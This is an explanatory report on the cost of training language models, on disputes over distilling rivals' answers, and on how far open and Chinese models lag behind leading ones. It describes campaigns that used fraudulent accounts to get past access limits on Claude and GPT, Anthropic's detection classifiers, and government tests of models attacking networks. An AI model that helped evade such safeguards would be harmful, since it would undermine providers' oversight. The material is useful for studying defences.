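| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | $0.4 million |

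These costs are almost certainly too low for Russia, where chips are harder to get, and for models with very few active parameters, which use chips less efficiently. Specialists who spoke to Vedomosti gave much higher figures for Yandex's Foundation model. One at a large cloud provider put the main training run at 150–450 million roubles (about $2–5 million). Alexander Gromov of the data company Data Light estimated 0.5–1 billion roubles ($6–12 million), including experiments and failed runs. Valentin Malykh, who heads a centre for developing language models, estimated about 4 billion roubles ($47 million). These estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, so they are not much help, and Yandex has not disclosed the cost.

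Gromov also thought that computing made up only 30 to 50 per cent of such a project's budget, and that data, staff and infrastructure took the rest. Yandex plans to spend 3.5 billion roubles (about $41 million) in 2026 on people who write and check training examples. A company that starts from Qwen still has to pay for much of this work if it wants good answers in Russian.

Adapting an existing model takes far less computing. Another Russian model, T-pro, started from Qwen 2.5, and its first stage of continued pre-training used 100 billion tokens, mostly Russian with some English (*T-pro-it-1.0*). For a model with 32 billion parameters, that takes 1.9 × 10²² operations, or about $32,000 of chip time on the same assumptions. Training a model of that size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would cost 150 times as much.

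For general ability, the extra spending on training from scratch is hard to justify when good weights are free. Sarvam's 105B model scored ten points higher than Sarvam-M, but it has more than four times as many parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released six months before Sarvam 105B, scored 15 points higher still. GigaChat 3.5 roughly matched DeepSeek V3.2, which Sber could have downloaded.

Training from scratch also gave these companies a tokeniser suited to their languages, a free choice of training text, and engineers who had completed a full training run. Sarvam says it is now ready to train much larger models. Whether that experience was worth the money depends on what the company builds next.

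In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models handled only 54 per cent of the tokens processed on its cloud platform for businesses, while the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek together handled more than a third, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026).

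## Training on a rival's answers: the dispute over distillation

A developer that trains its own weights still needs many examples of good answers, and another company's chatbot can write them more cheaply than people can. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. Since early 2025 both companies, and later the US government, have accused Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale.

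### How a student learns from a teacher's answers

Developers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The work usually has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, if possible with its working.
3. The developer throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
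4. The student learns to predict each token of the remaining answers from the prompt and the tokens before it.

The last step works like pre-training. For an answer of n tokens, the software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

where p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's first token, p₂ to its second, and so on. A token that the student expected with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the total before the division, and one that it expected with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. The calculation needs the teacher's text but not its weights, and the two models can have different architectures and tokenisers.

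Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match the teacher model's whole set of probabilities, including those for answers the teacher did not choose. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report* and worked on Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal enough for this method to work. He prefers to describe today's practice as training on synthetic data.

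Written reasoning is especially useful for training a student model. A student that sees only "17 × 24 = 408" learns little about how to multiply. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, the student only has to learn to combine steps that a decent model can already do. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation.

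A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning by creating tasks or grading the student's attempts, but the student has to make the attempts itself because it learns from its own successes and failures.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Alpaca and Vicuna, two well-known early imitators of ChatGPT from 2023, were Llama models fine-tuned on answers from OpenAI's models. The first imitators did not ask those models for their reasoning. Vicuna's makers claimed it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

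Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. The workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

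On standard tests of general knowledge, factual question answering and programming, however, the imitation models scored no higher than the models they started from, and sometimes lower. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't improve the results, but using a larger base model did. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, which impressed raters who lacked the time or knowledge to check the facts. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, for example, the best imitation model wrote a well-organised list in which every point was wrong.

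Imitation worked much better when it was limited to one task. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in one test of factual knowledge. After training on these, the student models came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation of a rival model would need either a huge and more varied set of its answers or a much better base model. They thought developers with a strong base model could already use imitation to avoid paying for human-written examples. Their negative result therefore applied to small models and small datasets, and by 2025 Chinese developers had much larger models and datasets.

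### What DeepSeek's distilled models added

DeepSeek released six smaller Qwen and Llama models with R1 in January 2025. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and used no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a recent AIME mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for the same base model trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning.

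For a small model, training on a good teacher's answers thus took less compute and worked better than learning by trial and error. The student models started from strong base models trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek could check the solutions before using them. The 2023 imitators had neither advantage. The experiment shows less about skills that are hard to check, and the method still depended on someone training R1 first.

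DeepSeek lets anyone train on R1's answers, but its experiment showed how much a developer could gain by training on a stronger model's reasoning without its owner's permission.

### The accusations

Soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated DeepSeek, among other companies, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Just Security reports that a year later OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

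In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported this as an alleged breach of "corporate law", but Anthropic mentioned only its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

Anthropic said the three companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic said it traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and that other companies confirmed some of its findings,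 but it did not publish the underlying logs.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) on 10 September. The table combines the counts from February with those from September, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). All the counts are minimums.

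| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
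| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

Anthropic says Alibaba turned Claude's written reasoning into fine-tuning data for three generations of Qwen, from 3.5 to 3.7, and also used Claude to build its training software and research new architectures. Those other uses may be just as useful to Alibaba, but they are not distillation, so the number of exchanges is a poorer measure of how much training text the company obtained.

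Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports a similar charge against DeepSeek. If the allegations are true, some customers who thought they were testing a Chinese model were testing an American one, and some of the conversations forwarded without their knowledge contained sensitive information.

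That month, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which operates abroad as Z.ai) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

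The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The large volume of answers shows that the companies considered them worth collecting, but not how good their models would have been without them.

Some details of the advisory are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek used answers from twelve models for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of the twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the original R1. The list makes more sense if it also covers later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run without OpenAI's services.

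The agencies make a more specific charge about Kimi K3, saying Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so any such data almost certainly went into the last stages of training. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class. Infobae and unwire.hk both link Fable with Zhipu, which reportedly gave up on Fable and turned to an older Claude model. These public accounts are hard to reconcile, though the government may have had evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

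Later accusations concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report in The Information, based on anonymous sources, that Moonshot relied heavily on Astra's answers for Kimi K3.1 Pro and that DeepSeek did the same for its October update of V4.1-Flash. OpenAI had announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot.

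### The replies

The accused companies have given few detailed answers. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. Alibaba had not replied to a Chinese state newspaper when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry called the American charges groundless.

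DeepSeek gave its fullest account of its training data in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. DeepSeek said it had trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added synthetic text. Some of those web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model could have learned from those answers indirectly. DeepSeek also said R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning.

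This account is plausible because DeepSeek had trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, which showed that the company could produce a reasoning model without a teacher model's worked solutions. But outsiders can't check the training data, and a 2025 statement about V3 and R1 doesn't address the accusations about 2026.

Tian is right that the technique is common. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and says AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies have also trained on competitors' answers. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The dispute is therefore mainly about permission, scale and the use of false accounts.

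Anthropic also argues that a student model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. This is a fair concern, because a developer who collects only coding answers does not collect the teacher's refusals. But the same danger exists with any capable open-weight model whose developer neglects safety training, regardless of where the training data came from.

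### How much text the exchanges contained

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens. If an average exchange contained 5,000 tokens, the February total comes to

16 million × 5,000 = 80 billion tokens.

The 80 billion tokens about coding and software tools are about 0.5 per cent of a pre-training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is close to what DeepSeek used for V3 and Moonshot for Kimi K2. They could not replace the trillions of tokens on many subjects that give a base model its broad knowledge.

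Eighty billion tokens is a lot for post-training; the Olmo team fine-tuned on a set of about 20 billion. Post-training can work with few examples because it mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows, for instance to plan a long task or decide when to test its code. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn ordinary Qwen and Llama models into good reasoners. The 80 billion tokens are also more than 500 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues tried, so their finding that broad imitation fails doesn't necessarily apply at this scale.

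On the same assumption, MiniMax collected 65 billion tokens of the total, Moonshot 17 billion and DeepSeek 0.75 billion. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model and thought it probably came from a small team's experiments.

The September counts are much larger, totalling about 190 million exchanges, or 950 billion tokens if each exchange averages 5,000. Alibaba's part alone would be 755 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus and nearly 38 times Olmo's fine-tuning set. That is enough to matter in the final phase of pre-training as well, for which the Olmo team selected 100 billion tokens of especially useful text.

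All these figures depend on the assumed length of each exchange. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and got a total of 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax in February. Exchanges are likely to be long in agentic coding because each request usually repeats the whole conversation so far, but this also means much of the text would be duplicated. A careful developer would also discard many answers, so a student model could be trained on far less text than Claude wrote.

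The agencies complain that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. On the same estimate, 80 billion tokens at an assumed $15 per million would cost $1.2 million, about a fifth of DeepSeek's figure. That figure already left out experiments and salaries, which were probably larger omissions. The missing sum is far greater if the agencies mean what DeepSeek would have spent to build a teacher as good as Claude or GPT, but companies don't normally include a supplier's research budget in their own costs.

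A developer that pays for Claude's answers is also using Anthropic's chips to generate its synthetic data. Lambert argues that Chinese developers, who can't get enough chips, find it much easier to get access to an American model than to smuggle tens of thousands of processors.

### Anthropic's defences

On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data distillers obtained by around 90 to 99 per cent, though it called the evidence early in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The company had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts.

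The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers now get 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", which is a cut of 90 to 99 per cent. This figure covers Claude's reasoning, and a student model can still learn something from ordinary answers and finished code.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measured the reported drop in attacks itself, on its own platform, and that nobody has audited the result. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a campaign it missed would look like a success for its defences. Distillers can also turn to other suppliers. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say that DeepSeek and Moonshot moved to OpenAI.

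Even a real cut of 90 per cent might leave a useful amount. If Alibaba had collected 755 billion tokens, a similar campaign after such a cut would yield about 75 billion, nearly four times Olmo's fine-tuning set. After a cut of 99 per cent, it would yield 7.5 billion, and the developer would have to choose its prompts much more carefully.

KultureGeek reports that Anthropic says it gave up revenue from trillions of tokens as a result of its defences. The company puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent, but on a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would affect 100,000 of them. Since September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

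The government agencies go further, according to Help Net Security. They suggest that companies send suspected distillers to less capable models, or vary the answers, without telling them. This would make the stolen data less valuable, but a legitimate customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers and wouldn't know to complain.

### The main reason or one factor?

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its findings, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, show that Chinese developers train quite openly on American models' answers and that the practice has spread from universities into industry. This evidence doesn't come from the American companies making the accusations.

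The examples are mostly small. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University further trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them. In April 2025 researchers at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans.

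These papers confirm the practice but not the scale that Anthropic alleges, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that it broke a supplier's terms. Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation in manufacturing to make AI cheaper, but it found no document telling companies to distil American models. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended the technique as standard and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. The US government has threatened sanctions.

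A US official familiar with those talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert's view is closer to theirs. He accepts that distillation can quickly give a model a skill that its developer has no process for training, but he doesn't think it was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. This is because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and researchers often find that a teacher model's answers unexpectedly make a student model worse. He wrote this in February, before Anthropic reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba.

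The two sides may partly be answering different questions. Without pre-training, a Chinese developer would have no model to improve, so distillation can't be the main reason its model works at all. But distillation could still be the main reason the model is only months behind Claude at agentic coding, and a useful test would have to measure that effect.

Anthropic could itself test how much a rival's answers can improve a model. It has records of the exchanges and can download the weights of several Chinese base models. It could fine-tune one copy of a base model on the answers that a Chinese company collected and another copy on the same amount of freely available text, then publish the difference in their scores. This comparison would not show whether the Chinese company used the answers that way. It would also leave out the reinforcement learning that normally follows, which might produce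 much of the same improvement without another model's answers.

Chinese companies could provide better evidence by letting outside reviewers see their training data and logs, as Upstage did when Ko accused it of copying. Reviewers would check what share of the post-training examples came from American models and whether the developer had run experiments without those examples. Without such access, researchers could compare how much Chinese models improved on different tasks. If distillation were the main reason for their progress, they should have improved most on the kinds of tasks that the companies sent to Claude, such as agentic coding. That pattern would only be suggestive, because every developer was working hard on agentic coding in 2026.

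Anthropic's new safeguards might provide another test of whether distillation is as important as the US official believes. If it is, and the safeguards work, models that Chinese companies post-train from late 2026 onwards should fall further behind in those skills. But the companies can still use data they collected earlier or train on another model's answers, and on 16 November the US government announced further limits on the chips they can buy. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was a lack of Claude's answers or a lack of chips.

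## How far behind the imitators are and what catching up costs

By DeepSeek's own test results, its V4-Pro model of April 2026 was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it eight months behind. The choice of tests and the rule for deciding when one model has matched another can each change the estimate by months.

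### Measuring a lag in months

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score and counting the months in between. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

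The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, which is a generous rule. If the open model's actual score had to be higher than the older model's, the average lag would be six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro by the strict rule, but it probably had by the generous rule, because the margin of error on each score is several points.

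Epoch's average also includes waiting time, since the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Measuring only on release dates gives shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), uses this method with the Artificial Analysis index and finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

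Chinese models have lagged further behind than open-weight models in general. Epoch AI found that they have trailed American models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The difference is probably partly because Meta's Llama models count as open-weight but not as Chinese.

### The lag in hacking ability

Governments pay particular attention to the lag in hacking ability because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 separate tasks, with difficulty ranging from technically minded beginner to expert. In the other, models attempted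 a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the tasks. On the network it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. AISI's range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

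AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that showed unusually large gains in hacking ability in April.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed that gap somewhat in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. The agencies also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so for 20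 of the flaws on average. The agencies ran only a few tests on K3, so its overall level is less certain than that of the other models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, a slightly larger gap than AISI had estimated earlier. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap has widened. A model that far behind can evidently still be dangerous. Two weeks later Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

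### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro

CAISI gave V4-Pro nine benchmarks in five subjects. It treated the models like students sitting an exam and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, so that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. If V4-Pro had a 50 per cent chance of solving a question, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93 per cent. V4-Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

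The single score hides large differences between skills:

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, school mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
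| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4-Pro was level in mathematics but far behind in puzzles, program rewriting and hacking. CAISI weighted the subjects equally, and a different weighting would have changed its estimate of how many months behind V4-Pro was.

The questions in ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on them. This may partly explain V4-Pro's weak results on those tests, but the gap was just as wide on the hacking test, which was public. V4-Pro may be worse at long, unfamiliar tasks. The mathematics tests are too easy for current models to have shown a large gap.

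The US government has a political interest in the result because it accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. CAISI took sensible precautions by choosing the benchmarks before seeing any results, running DeepSeek's weights on its own servers and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. But outsiders cannot repeat the private tests.

In July CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Zhipu had said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored about 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 61 per cent.

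*How far behind are open models?*, by the developers of the WeirdML benchmark, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which supports CAISI's use of private tests. But it also warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which can make the models look worse than they are. CAISI avoided that problem by hosting the models itself.

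Epoch points out that leading companies also keep some of their best models private. All these estimates measure the lag behind models that testers could use, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

### Why following is cheaper than leading

A company that tries something new has to pay for the attempts that fail. A follower already knows that the goal is achievable and often knows roughly how to reach it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power.

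Followers can also read published methods, buy newer chips and train on a stronger model's answers, which Epoch AI guesses can cut the computing needed several times over. But they still have to experiment. Epoch compared the research computing that MiniMax and Zhipu reported when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange with the cost of their final training runs, and found that both had spent much more on experiments.

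Even a follower that knew a rival's whole method on the day of release might need three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Training time alone could account for much of a four-month lag.

### How fast the cost falls

Better algorithms and training data reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how fast it falls. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for pre-training fell threefold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated threefold, while Ho and colleagues' newer estimate was sixfold. The essay gives a best guess of tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

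*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a faster decline in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. For each level of the Artificial Analysis index, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computing than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author expected a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

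The individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, so the method is very sensitive to the choice of models. Epoch's data show how extreme rates can arise. By its estimates, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 used about an eighth of the computing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older and scored about the same. If that pace continued for a year, the computing needed for a given score would fall several thousandfold. More likely, DeepSeek was more efficient than Anthropic at that time.

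A comparison over a longer period gives a more believable rate. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used less than a sixth of the computing, so the computing needed fell by a factor of nearly three a year. The true rate was probably higher, because V3 also scored seven points more than GPT-4 on Epoch's index.

Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, which exaggerates the gains. One of the sharpest critics still predicted that the computing needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall about 13-fold in a year, and the author also thought this quite likely.

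Small developers may not get the full benefit of this progress. Epoch thinks better training data may explain most of it, and companies rarely publish their data. Some methods also save more computing in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, an older kind of network needed 6.3 times as much computing as a transformer to do equally well in a run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶.

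### What a $100 million capability costs later

Suppose a leading company spends $100 million on the computing to reach some capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a follower pays

$100 million ÷ gᵗ.

| Yearly gain | Estimate | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024) | $69 million | $33 million | $11 million |
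| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues (2025) | $55 million | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | $46 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | $37 million | $5 million | $250,000 |

At any of these rates, a company that waits two years can match the capability cheaply. A company that wants to follow within four months saves much less, so it needs a large budget or some other way to reduce the computing required.

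Moonshot seems to have found a way to nearly match GPT-5 with much less computing. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. Even if the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell tenfold each year, six months of progress would explain only about a threefold reduction. Moonshot may have trained more efficiently than OpenAI or learned from stronger models' answers. The estimate for GPT-5 could also be far off, since Epoch calls it speculative.

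The example covers only the computing for a successful final run. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took 10 to 23 per cent of research computing at three companies. At those shares, a follower with an $11 million final run would spend about $48–110 million on computing in total. But it can probably skip some experiments, and SemiAnalysis estimated only $15 million for Motif 3, including experiments.

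Salaries can exceed the cost of the final run. Epoch estimates that a junior researcher earns $100,000–200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic. A hundred people at $150,000 each would cost $15 million a year. Data can cost even more. Yandex plans to spend about $41 million in 2026 on people who write and check training examples.

Newer chips reduce the cost. If a dollar bought 30 per cent more computing each year, an $11 million cost would fall to about $6.6 million after two years.

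Serving users is an extra cost that grows with the number of users. Chinese developers charge little for it. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's network attack cost about $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But Opus is an expensive model. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of about the same ability. V4-Pro was up to 53 per cent cheaper on five of seven tests and up to 41 per cent more expensive on the other two.

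### Can a follower overtake?

Kimi K3 provides the best evidence that an imitator can catch up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites in tests by Arena, which has users compare models' answers. K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on general text, at 40 per cent lower cost. A week later, AISI and CAISI found it far behind the best American models at hacking. K3 had therefore overtaken its rivals in one commercially important skill, which is much less than the headline claims.

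A follower can also win customers without overtaking the leaders. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

The longer record supports the view that imitators follow the leaders without overtaking them. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses the WeirdML benchmark to compare earlier generations and finds that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. The lag shortened, but Epoch's comparison of countries found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model in November 2025, but still behind the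 leading American models.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying methods and training on a rival's answers can bring a company close to the leader, but that it must improve faster on its own to get ahead. Scarce computing may encourage bolder ideas, and DeepSeek's latent attention shows that smaller companies can have good ones. But Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so it could test many more ideas. Leading companies have also had good ideas, such as the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, which Google and OpenAI developed. Epoch AI concludes that a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing probably cannot compete at the frontier, though it does not rule out a breakthrough that changes this.

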